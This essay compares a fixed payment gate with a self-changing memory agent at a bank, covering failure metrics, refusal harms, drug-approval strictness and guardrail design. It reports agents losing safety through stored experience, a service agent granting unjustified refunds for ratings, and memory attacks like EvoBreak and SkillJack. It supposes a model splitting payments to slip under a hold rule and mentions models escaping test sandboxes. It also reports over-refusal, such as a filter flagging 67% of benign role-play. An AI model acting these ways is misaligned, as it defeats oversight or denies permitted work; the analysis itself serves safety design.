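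When the Act became law in 2024, its rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Kaptein and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the date in March 2026, although the European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. Under that proposal, the rules would apply by December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and by August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A bank planning a loan agent should therefore check which date now applies.

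In the United States, leading AI companies agreed to outside auditors and standards for internal controls under a White House accord of September 2026. Outside auditors have less reason than a company's own staff to overlook a problem, but they too could spend their time checking that records are complete. They would learn more about harm by sending the company's agents dangerous requests and counting how many the controls stop.

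## Why adaptive agents have no matching change events

The memory agent has no list of changes to compare with the gate's 40 updates, although it probably changed far more often during the year. Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem, because the agent changes during its ordinary work rather than through releases.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, describe how this happens. They write the agent's state at step t as

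Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where Θ is the model's parameters, M its memory, T its tools and skills, and W its workflows, including how it passes work to other agents. Any task can lead to a change in this state:

1. The agent does the task and receives feedback, such as a customer's rating.
2. An update mechanism turns the record of the task into a set of candidate updates.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate or none, based on how useful each one looks and whether it meets the conditions for safety and authorisation.
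4. The system commits the chosen update, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. The result is Aₜ₊₁, the state in which the agent starts its next task.

For example, in March the memory agent receives an invoice from a long-standing supplier with a new account number. Staff phone the supplier, who confirms the number, and the agent pays. It then stores a note that this supplier changed its account and that the new number was genuine. With this note stored, the agent that handles the next invoice is slightly different.

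The note has no clear lead time. The agent stored it in March, but it changes nothing until the agent retrieves it for some later payment, perhaps in September. Its lead time could be zero or six months, depending on which moment counts as the change.

### True notes that lead to bad payments

Failed changes are also hard to identify. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless stored experience can become unsafe when an agent reuses it with wider authority than it had at first. They give the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more." On a web page, this is an untrusted claim. As a stored preference, it affects one person's purchases. As a workflow rule, the same wording can affect many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls it can cause the agent to spend money.

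The same could happen at the bank. By summer the agent has a dozen notes about suppliers whose new accounts were genuine, and it condenses them into the lesson that account changes from long-standing suppliers are usually genuine. The lesson is also true, but it leaves out that staff phoned each supplier first. In September the agent applies it to a fake invoice and pays a thief.

None of the 13 notes is false, so an inspector who checked each one when the agent wrote it would have found no failure. Chen and colleagues cite research on EvoBreak, an attack in which experiences that are harmless individually become harmful when an agent uses them together, so no single change is the failure.

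Changes are also difficult to reverse, although the definition of a failed change depends on reversal. Staff could delete the dozen original notes but leave the general lesson in place. In another study in the survey, on an attack called SkillJack, malicious behaviour persisted in an agent's skills after the researchers removed the records it came from. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repair reaches everything an agent derived from a bad record.

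### What experiments on memory have found

These problems matter because stored experience can make an agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with a coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The agent worked through a set of real software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, both with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

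In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. Seven leading models gave no unsafe answers without the histories, but an average of 71.8% of their answers were unsafe with them. An answer was unsafe if the model copied whatever had earned good feedback at the expense of the user or the company. In one medical case, a model reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The result shows that memory can easily mislead a model, but because the researchers designed the histories themselves, it doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

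They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every tenth conversation. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at conversation 60. The logs showed that between conversations 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The stored record was accurate, since the customer had been pleased. If the agent stored one record per conversation, a single record out of 60 caused most of the collapse.

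Shao and colleagues followed two self-retraining models through 200 training steps and found that both got worse gradually, with no single step causing the decline. A list of changes would therefore contain one decisive event for the service agent but 200 minor ones for each retrained model.

The sudden collapse comes from one scenario with one model and only ten test requests, so each answer moves the result by 10 percentage points. The broader finding that memory can reduce safety has more support. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven models became less safe.

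Retrieved experience also lengthens the model's input, which can itself affect behaviour. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
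| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer input had little effect, so the content of the experience must account for most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one, and concluded that the stored experience mostly described how to complete tasks, which made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. In tests on household tasks, safety fell soon after the agents began to learn and did not recover. Storing examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

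This makes failed memory writes hard to count. Every stored experience came from a harmless task, so a reviewer could have approved them all and reported a change failure rate of 0%, even as the share of the harmful tasks that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%.

Adaptive agents do not always become less safe. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 191 test cases over three rounds, starting each agent with a mixture of accurate and misleading memories. In the 108 question-and-answer cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 84% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the unsafe rate rose from 85% to 89%. In the other 83 cases, which involved tools, it rose from 76% to 84% even without the biased user. The rates were high from the start because the researchers had planted the misleading memories.

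The effect of the histories also depends on the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten of them gave at most 10% unsafe answers without the histories and at least 90% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the histories. All 11 models date from January 2026 or earlier, so the strongest current models may do better or worse.

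Liu and colleagues also found a case in which adaptation seemed to improve safety. For 48 hours they let agents read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and change their own files. They then gave the core instructions that one agent had rewritten for itself to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The number of successful attacks fell for every model, most clearly from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, though for two models it fell by one. The researchers point out that unusually many of the site's popular posts were about security, so agents that spent the time elsewhere might not have improved.

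The agents saved what they learned in six forms, including new text files, program code, skills and their core instructions. Counting only memory writes would have missed most of these.

### The unit decides the winner

Suppose the bank does record every memory write. The agent makes 20,000 writes in a year, but it merges and deletes so many notes that only several thousand exist at any time. Suppose investigators also manage to agree that 10 of the writes went wrong. The agent's failure rate is 10 / 20,000 = 0.05%, and the gate's is 1 / 40 = 2.5%, so the agent looks 50 times as reliable.

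A defender of the gate could fairly object that the two kinds of change are very different. A gate update may take several people a week and apply to every payment, while a typical note might record that a supplier sends its invoices on Mondays. The defender could propose counting failures per year instead. By that measure the gate looks ten times as reliable, because it had 1 failure and the agent had 10.

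But counting failed updates per year favours systems that rarely change. A gate that was never updated would have no failed updates, however out of date its rules were.

Neither count includes the harm. Suppose the agent's mistakes led to 30 harmful transfers over the year, while the gate let through 210 before staff introduced a rule against the fake invoices. The order reverses again:

| Measure | Gate | Memory agent | Better result |
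|---|---|---|---|
| Failed changes per change | 2.5% | 0.05% | Memory agent |
| Failed changes per year | 1 | 10 | Gate |
| Harmful transfers per year | 210 | 30 | Memory agent |

These figures are invented, and if the agent's count of harmful transfers were 300, the gate would do better in the last row. They show only that an honest analyst could rate either design as better, depending on what they chose to count.

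The bank could also count versions of the agent, as software teams do, but it would first have to decide what a version is. A version could be a nightly copy of the agent's memory, a weekly copy, or a new software release from the engineers. Suppose there were four releases, all successful, and the 10 bad writes happened in 10 different weeks.

| What counts as a version | Versions per year | Versions that failed | Failure rate |
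|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly copy of the memory | 365 | 10 | 2.7% |
| Weekly copy of the memory | 52 | 10 | 19% |
| Software release | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The agent and its mistakes are the same in every row, but its failure rate depends on what counts as a change. If each nightly copy counts, the rate is almost identical to the gate's 2.5%. If each weekly copy counts, it is nearly eight times as high. If only software releases count, it is zero, because that count leaves out everything the agent learned.

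A measured shift in behaviour is a more promising unit, because it does not depend on how a system stores its changes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way to measure it. The researchers gave models the same task with no memory, neutral memory or biased memory, and recorded what share of the settings in a tool call changed for the worse. They define drift as

Δ = r_b − r_n

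where r_b is that share with biased memory and r_n the share with neutral memory. If 15% of the settings got worse with biased memory and 4% with neutral memory, the drift would be 11 percentage points. Subtracting the neutral result removes the effect of simply having a memory. All the models they tested drifted.

The bank could apply the same idea to both designs by sending each 200 fake invoices every week and counting how many get through. It could record a change event whenever the number rises by more than 10 from one week to the next. This would catch a sudden collapse like the one at round 60. But if the number rose by 4 each week for five weeks, the agent would miss 20 more fake invoices than before and the bank would record no event. Comparing each result with the first week's would catch this after three weeks of increases, when the total rise reached 12.

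Even then, the number of events depends on the threshold and on which invoices are in the test. The bank would learn more from the test results, which show how many fake invoices each design lets through now. That is close to a measure of harm, so the bank no longer needs to count changes.

### What changes around a fixed gate

The gate has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a rule holds every payment above $1,000 to an unfamiliar account, and the bank replaces the language model behind the gate with a more capable one. The new model starts splitting payments to finish its tasks faster, because a payment of $3,600 gets held but four payments of $900 go straight through. The rule no longer works, but nobody has edited it, so the list of gate updates hasn't changed.

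Chen and colleagues discuss a related idea, authorisation continuity, which is whether a permission remains valid after the agent or its surroundings change. They describe a model in which each permission has a ceiling on what it can allow and a separate list of the changes to the agent under which it remains valid. The AWS rule that lets an agent refund less than $500 has only the ceiling. If the company granted that permission because the agent always required a receipt, and the agent stops requiring one after its model is replaced, every refund may still be under $500, but the reason for trusting the agent has gone.

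The environment around the gate also changes, and researchers have begun to test how agents cope. *EvoArena* (2026), for example, is a set of tests in which software workflows, program code and user preferences change as the agent works.

Counting all these changes would dilute the bank's failure rate, just as splitting its updates does. If the bank counted 3 model replacements and 6,000 edits to the database of supplier accounts along with its 40 rule updates, a single failure would give a rate of less than 0.02%.

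The gate's problem is milder for two reasons. The gate still gives the same answer to the same input, so an investigator can at least rule out a change in the rules. The largest changes around it, such as a new model, also happen on known dates. The bank can run its 200 fake invoices through the whole system on the day a new model arrives, before any customer's payment depends on it. The memory agent changes a little after almost every lesson, so the bank has no comparable day for testing it. Changes in the outside world are equally hard to date for both designs.

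### Packaging adaptation into releases

Engineers can give an adaptive agent change events by freezing and testing its updates before it uses them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered how to do this for medical software in a 2019 discussion paper. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* contrasts "locked" algorithms with adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different reading next month. Most of the AI software the FDA had approved by then was locked. In these terms, the gate's rules are locked between updates and the memory agent is adaptive.

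The paper divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data. The update comes later, when the new version goes into use. Because the stages are separate, even an adaptive system has a dated update that someone can test and reverse.

The agency turned this into a practical scheme. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks a manufacturer that wants to keep improving an AI device to submit a plan with three parts:

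- a description of the specific changes it intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The recommendations are not binding, but they show that a regulator can accept software that keeps changing if someone has defined the changes and tests in advance.

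The bank could run its memory agent similarly. During the week, the agent would write new notes to a draft copy of its memory, which it would not use for real payments. Every Sunday, software would test the draft on 200 fake invoices and 2,000 genuine ones and release it only if it passed limits the bank had set beforehand. The agent would then have 52 dated events a year, each with a result and a saved version to go back to. A guardrail whose rules change through feedback, such as VEPA, could follow the same schedule.

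This would probably make the agent safer. The tests check how the agent behaves with all its notes together, so they could detect the kind of decline Zhao and colleagues found, which reviewing notes one at a time would not reveal. They would still miss any danger the test invoices did not cover.

Testing only on Sundays delays what the agent learns. If lessons arrive evenly through the week, each waits an average of three and a half days. In that time, a fraud that causes 5 harmful transfers a day would cause 17 or 18 that an agent with immediate learning might have stopped. The bank could test every night instead, but each test would then have to be cheap enough to repeat 365 times a year.

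A plan also has to describe the changes in advance, which is easier for a device that reads scans than for an agent that might learn anything. Although the bank cannot list the frauds its agent will discover, it can list the kinds of lesson the agent may keep, such as warning signs in invoices, and exclude others, such as reasons to skip a phone call.

Even after this work, the agent's 52 weekly batches would not be comparable to the gate's 40 updates. An average batch would contain about 385 memory writes, whereas a gate update may contain a single rule. A failed batch would also mean something different from a failed rule, because the bank would have to discard hundreds of good notes to remove one bad one.

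DORA's guidance rules out such a comparison. Harvey says the metrics work for any technology, including large language models, but suit one application or service at a time. Harvey lists "disparate comparisons" as a common mistake, giving the example of a mobile app and a mainframe system. A gate and a self-changing agent differ at least as much as those two. Harvey also advises teams to improve on their own past results rather than compete with other teams. The bank could follow this advice by checking whether fewer of the agent's weekly batches fail this year than last.

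### Harm per payment

Both designs make payments, and a payment is the same to a customer under either design. If each design handles 12 million payments a year, the gate's 210 harmful transfers come to 17.5 per million payments and the agent's 30 to 2.5 per million. Neither figure depends on how often a system changed or whether the changes were rules, notes or new parameters. Both also include harm that no recorded change caused, such as the thefts that happened because the gate had no rule against fake invoices.

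The bank still has to define an action carefully. If it counted every tool call as an action and the agent made five calls per payment, the same 30 harmful transfers would come to 0.5 per million actions. An agent could then look safer by querying the same account twice. The bank can prevent this by dividing by the number of payments customers request, which neither design can inflate. It should also divide the number of honest payments each design wrongly refuses by that same number.

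Harm can also be counted in more than one way. The 210 transfers under the gate cost customers $420,000. If the agent's 30 transfers averaged $20,000 each, they would cost $600,000. The agent would then have fewer victims per million payments, but customers would lose more money, $50,000 per million payments compared with $35,000 under the gate.

The bank would have to decide whether seven times as many victims are worse than a loss that is $180,000 larger. People can use both figures to argue about which matters more to customers. They have no such basis for deciding whether a memory write is equivalent to a rule update, because customers lose money only when an agent makes a bad payment, not when it writes a note.

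## Harm from rules that stay unchanged

The gate's 210 harmful transfers went to thieves because the bank had no rule against fake invoices for 42 days. None came from a failed update. Harm from not adapting is the harm that a timely rule change would have prevented, so its size depends on what counts as timely. If good monitoring and a quick decision could have put a working rule in force on day 5, the first 25 thefts were unavoidable and the other 185 were harm from not adapting.

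The rule that ended those thefts can itself go out of date. Suppose it refuses any payment above $1,000 to an account the bank has never paid before, and nobody edits it for two years. Two kinds of harm can follow:

- A missed danger is a new threat that the old rules let through. Thieves learn to send a small invoice for $50 first. Once the bank has paid it, the account counts as familiar, and the gate allows the next invoice for $2,000. In its first year the rule stopped 900 of 1,000 attempted thefts, but now it stops only 300 of 1,000.
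- An outdated refusal is a legitimate action that the old rules still block. Many suppliers have moved to a payment service that creates a new account number for every invoice, so the gate now refuses more than 100 honest payments a day.

Neither harm affects the bank's three process metrics. Nobody has committed a change or released an update, so there is no lead time to measure and no update that could fail. The log has a full entry for every theft the gate allowed and every honest payment it refused. Adaptive systems can have the same gap, as when AdaptiveGuard's trigger never fired on misinformation in ordinary sentences.

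Leaving a poor rule unchanged can even improve a bank's process metrics. If a better rule would take weeks to write and might well need a quick repair, a bank that makes only easy updates will have a lower change failure rate than one that attempts the better rule.

### Policy drift

Political scientists once had a similar problem in studying American social policy. Governments had passed few fundamental changes to welfare states by the early 2000s, so most of these researchers had concluded that welfare states were surviving attempts to cut them back. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most US programmes had resisted radical cuts but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. In the early 1990s, for example, opponents defeated an attempt to extend health coverage while private benefits were declining. A researcher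 who studied only changes to existing programmes would have treated that defeat as a "nonevent", although it left many people without protection.

Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use Hacker's term "drift" for a substantial change in a policy's effects that happens because circumstances change while the formal rules and their interpretation stay the same. For example, a minimum wage that does not rise with inflation loses value every year. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors enforces the law less thoroughly as the population grows.

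The bank's rule drifts in the same way. If prices rise by 3% a year, then after ten years $1,000 will buy only what $744 bought when staff wrote the rule. The gate will block payments that would once have been well below the limit, though nobody has decided to make it stricter.

Drift can be deliberate. Hacker mainly argued that opponents of a popular programme can weaken it by blocking updates, which attracts less attention than a vote to cut it. At the bank, a fraud manager whose bonus depends on preventing theft has little reason to relax the rule if another department handles the complaints. Unlike Congress, though, the bank can change a rule in days, so drift there is more likely to happen because nobody has noticed the problem or has the job of fixing it.

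Some drift is easy to prevent. Galvin and Hacker give inflation indexing as an example of a provision that updates a rule automatically. The bank could link its $1,000 limit to a published price index, and the gate would remain deterministic as long as the log recorded the index value. But staff cannot write a formula in advance for methods of theft that do not exist yet.

Galvin and Hacker also explain why drift rarely causes public anger. Anyone who objects to it has to claim that an update would have led to a better result than the one people got. That claim is especially hard to prove for refused actions.

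### Why refusals are hard to check

When the gate allows a theft, the customer usually notices the missing money and tells the bank, but when it refuses a payment, nobody finds out whether the money would have gone to a thief. This one-sided feedback is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge releases that person, and judges do not release people at random.

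D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from work on software for small loans. If loan officers had approved a borrower the software would have refused, D'Amour could check whether that borrower had repaid. But applicants whom the officers refused and the software would have approved had no repayment record, because they received no loan.

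The bank can therefore test a stricter rule on old payments but not a looser one. Stripe, a payments company, gives its customers the same warning about rules that allow payments: they cannot know which of the charges they blocked would have been fraudulent.

Without more data, the bank can only calculate limits. In the simplest case D'Amour discusses, the gap between the best and worst possible results for the new system is:

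U − L = (1 + ℓ) × P(D = 1, A = 0)

Here D = 1 means the existing system refused the case, A = 0 means the new one would allow it, and ℓ is the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a wrong approval. Suppose a looser rule would release 1,000 payments that the gate refused, a theft costs $2,000, and delaying an honest payment costs $20. The looser rule would cost customers $2 million if all 1,000 payments were thefts and save them $20,000 if all were honest. A cautious manager who sees that range will probably keep the old rule.

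Human decisions provide some extra evidence because people decide similar cases differently. One judge releases defendants whom another would detain, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation to compare software with judges. A deterministic gate, by contrast, refuses every payment that meets the same conditions, so the bank never sees what would have happened if it had allowed them.

One-sided feedback also makes it harder to build the next version. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud models, describes a model that scored each payment's risk and blocked those with high scores. A year later, the team trained a new model with the same method and amount of data, and it did much worse. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the second had far fewer examples of fraud to learn from. Fraudsters had also adapted, but Manapat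 did not think this explained such a large drop.

### Letting some refused payments through

Stripe responded by allowing a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's invented example of a million payments, the model would block any payment with a risk score above 50. The company lets through a random 5% of those high-scoring payments and waits to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

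| Payments | Number | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, all allowed | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
| High score, released at random | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimate for all high scores | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

Each released payment had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so it stands for 20 payments like it. The general formula is:

estimated total = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of releasing payment i, and yᵢ is 1 if the payment was honest and 0 if it was not. In the example, 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 honest payments. The same calculation gives 80,000 fraudulent ones, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the random release, the company would know about the 10,000 frauds it missed but have no idea that it was turning away 20,000 honest customers.

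Releasing the same share of payments at every score is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little by letting it through. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. A risk team might budget for the resulting fraud losses, say $10,000 a month. But if the release rate for the highest scores is too low, the estimates become unstable. A released payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's figures jumped whenever one of these entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring.

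The cases also have to be independent. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole session. Results arrive slowly because a cardholder may take two months to notice the fraud.

The bank could use this method on its old rule, under which the gate blocks 40,000 payments a year. If the bank releases 2,000 of them at random and 15 turn out to be thefts, it can estimate that the rule stops 15 × 20 = 300 thefts a year and blocks 39,700 legitimate payments. At $2,000 per theft and $20 per delayed payment, the rule prevents losses of $600,000 and causes harm of $794,000. The 15 thefts in the experiment cost $30,000, which the bank should refund.

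That does not prove that the bank should drop the rule. With only 15 thefts in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 490 a year, and at the upper end the rule is still worth having. Thieves would also return to their old method if the rule disappeared. A narrower rule that recognises the payment service's accounts would be better, and the bank can use the same 2,000 payments to estimate how several such rules would perform.

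A deterministic gate can still make random releases if the bank draws the random number outside the gate and passes it in as an input. If the bank logs that number, an auditor who reruns the decision will get the same result. Manapat's team similarly logged the original decision, the probability of release and the final action.

### When random release is wrong

Random release is unethical when the possible harm is severe or permanent, or when it falls on people who have not agreed to the risk and whom nobody can compensate. A bank can repay a customer whose money it has put at risk, but a hospital cannot do the same for a patient if it lets one in 20 of its agent's dangerous dose orders through the gate to see what happens. Random release may also be illegal, for example if the law forbids payments to a particular account. Even with ordinary payments, a refund does not undo the help that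 the money gave to a criminal.

Engineers can instead replay refused actions in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system with fake money and data. If the gate refused a command because it might delete customer records, they can run the command on the copy and see whether it deletes them. The sandbox has to be properly sealed, unlike those in the tests where Anthropic's models reached real outside systems. Engineers also cannot use it to learn facts about the outside world, such as whether the owner of an account is a thief.

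For questions like that, staff can investigate a random sample of refusals without releasing any of them. If they phone the suppliers behind 5% of the refused payments, each answer again represents 20 refused payments. This takes more labour and relies on people's judgement instead of an observed outcome, but nobody loses money to produce the estimate. The hospital could likewise ask two pharmacists to review a random sample of refused orders.

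### The argument over drug approval

The longest-running debate about the harm of refusals is in drug regulation. Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to give the FDA evidence that the drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that the drug worked, after thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had kept off the US market, caused severe birth defects in Europe.

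The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what Americans lost as a result. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the change, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so the new law seemed to account for the whole drop.

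Peltzman estimated from sales that consumers had wasted little on ineffective drugs before 1962, which suggests that the decline in new drugs was not just a loss of useless ones. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman put the savings on ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year, against losses of $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

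The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Peltzman's model already allowed for the earlier decline, and he considered the FDA's list of important drugs subjective. The critics' stronger objection was that heavy sales do not prove a drug is valuable, because doctors may often prescribe a drug that experts think patients should hardly ever take. The 1973 paper also left out the law's effects on safety, which he treated separately and more tentatively.

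At a Senate hearing, Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing, and said his case failed without one. This was an unfair test, because many of the losses Peltzman had estimated came from drugs that companies never developed, so he could not name them. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs that were on sale in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Quick approval of practolol would have harmed people, so refusing a drug is not necessarily a mistake.

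Evidence about specific drugs eventually changed minds at the FDA. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter policy. FDA officials took this work seriously and found that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, partly because one sceptical official had the power to block them. In 1974 the head of the agency's drug bureau withdrew its earlier claim that Americans were not missing any valuable treatments.

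FDA officials had reason to prefer refusing a drug to approving it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings on bad approvals, but that the agency could not find one on a failure to approve a drug. FEE's opinion article *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes people who die for lack of an unapproved drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard", because newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the people a missing one would have saved.

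Later research suggests that faster drug reviews can be worth a lot. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that laws under which drug companies pay fees towards faster reviews raised consumer welfare by between $5 billion and $19 billion. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds a harm that simple accounts of delay omit, which is that some people turned to unproven remedies that the FDA did not regulate while they waited for COVID-19 vaccines. Similarly, if the bank's gate rejects too many honest invoices, staff may start paying them by hand without any check.

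### How strict a rule should be

When regulators judge whether a drug works, they can make a Type I error, which is approving a drug that does not work, or a Type II error, which is rejecting one that does. The usual standard allows at most a 2.5% chance of a Type I error, whatever the disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which standard would do the least total harm. They add the harm and delay that the trial itself causes to the expected cost of a wrong decision, and choose the standard and the size of trial that make the total smallest. They calculate the cost of a wrong decision as follows:

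expected cost of a wrong decision = P(drug fails) × α × C₁ + P(drug works) × β × C₂

Here α and β are the chances of a Type I and a Type II error, and C₁ and C₂ are the harm each error does. For C₁ they use the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death. For C₂ they use the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, so rejecting a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a bad one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less for prostate cancer.

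Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) conclude in the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that the best limit on the Type I error rate is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. By their estimates, the usual 2.5% limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

The exact percentages depend on debatable assumptions. The 2015 calculation assumes that every drug has an even chance of working, and if fewer drugs work, the best standard is stricter. It also assumes that an ineffective drug does the same average harm whatever disease it is meant to treat, although cancer drugs can be very toxic. The calculation still shows that a single threshold cannot be right for every case when the consequences of error differ so much.

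The bank can use the same reasoning. Let T be the loss from a theft and R the harm from refusing an honest payment. The gate should refuse a payment if the probability that it is a theft exceeds:

p = R / (R + T)

With T = $2,000 and R = $20, the threshold is about 1%. Only 0.75% of the payments that the old rule refuses are thefts, so the rule now seems to do more harm than good. If refusing a rent payment would cost the tenant $500 in fees, the threshold rises to 20%. A rule can therefore become too strict because refusals have become more harmful, even if thieves behave as before.

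### Refusals by AI safeguards

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) argues that an AI guardrail with one general definition of harm will be too permissive towards new risks and too restrictive towards legitimate actions in a particular workplace. For example, a rule against sharing information from someone in a confidential job may stop a professional from passing on facts that are already public. A rule that lets colleagues share information freely may expose a client's insurance details.

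The clearest figure on wrongful refusals comes from Sangfor's filter, which flagged 67% of benign role-play requests before its update. That rate applies to one kind of request, and the filter judges conversations, not an agent's actions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a typical gate refuses legitimate work. Adaptive agents can also become too cautious, as Zhao and colleagues found with agents that stored examples of refusals.

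Kim and colleagues leave the original guardrail fixed and add a memory of lessons from users' complaints. Complaints are rare and often mistaken, so the system relies on a general lesson only once enough cases support it. If s cases support a lesson and c contradict it, including the complaints that first suggested it, the system models the lesson's accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses a low percentile as a cautious estimate. At the 5th percentile, a lesson with one supporting case and no contradictions gets 0.22, while one with 20 supporting cases and no contradictions gets 0.87 because it has much more evidence.

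In tests on privacy decisions and harmful agent tasks, this system consistently did better than other guardrails with memory, and it still worked well when 20% of the complaints were wrong. But the tests were simulations, and the researchers knew the right answer to every case, including the refused ones. A bank would learn of a wrongful refusal only if the customer complained and someone confirmed that the payment was legitimate.

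This guardrail is not a fixed gate, because its memory changes without a person approving each lesson. Staff could still use the calculation to decide when they have enough complaints to justify changing a rule.

### The case for leaving rules alone

Some people would accept all these harms. One advocate of putting an agent's basic prohibitions in firmware, so that the agent cannot learn to bypass them, admits that nobody could then correct a mistake in them. The advocate still prefers a system that is wrong but safe to one that people can update unsafely.

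Keeping rules fixed has considerable advantages. An attacker or an impatient manager can use any procedure for changing a rule to weaken it. People can plan around a flaw that never changes, and several Cloudflare outages began with a change that somebody thought was safe. Refusing a change usually leaves things as they were.

But a wrong rule is safe only if its mistakes are harmless refusals. The bank's rule also wrongly allows $2,000 thefts after a $50 payment, and making the rule permanent would let those thefts continue. The firmware proposal would ban any action that is more than 65% likely to kill someone. If experience showed that the threshold should be 5%, nobody could lower it.

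A defender of fixed gates might answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people think pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull a stranger out. On this view, a bank that causes thefts with a careless update has acted worse than one that fails to prevent them.

The distinction between causing and allowing harm is reasonable, but it does not excuse the bank for leaving a rule unchanged. When the gate refuses a rent payment, the bank is actively stopping customers from using their own money. When the agent pays a thief, the bank sends the money, whether or not anyone edited a rule that year. The bank has also promised to protect its customers, so it cannot excuse a harm by saying that it merely allowed it. The distinction matters more when nobody is entitled to the action, such as when a chatbot declines to help a stranger write a crime novel.

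Irreversibility is a better reason for caution. Stolen money is rarely recovered, whereas a refused payment can often go out the next day, so it makes sense for a bank to refuse while it finds out more. But waiting is useful only if the bank can act on what it learns, so the same concern about irreversibility counts against a rule that nobody can ever change.

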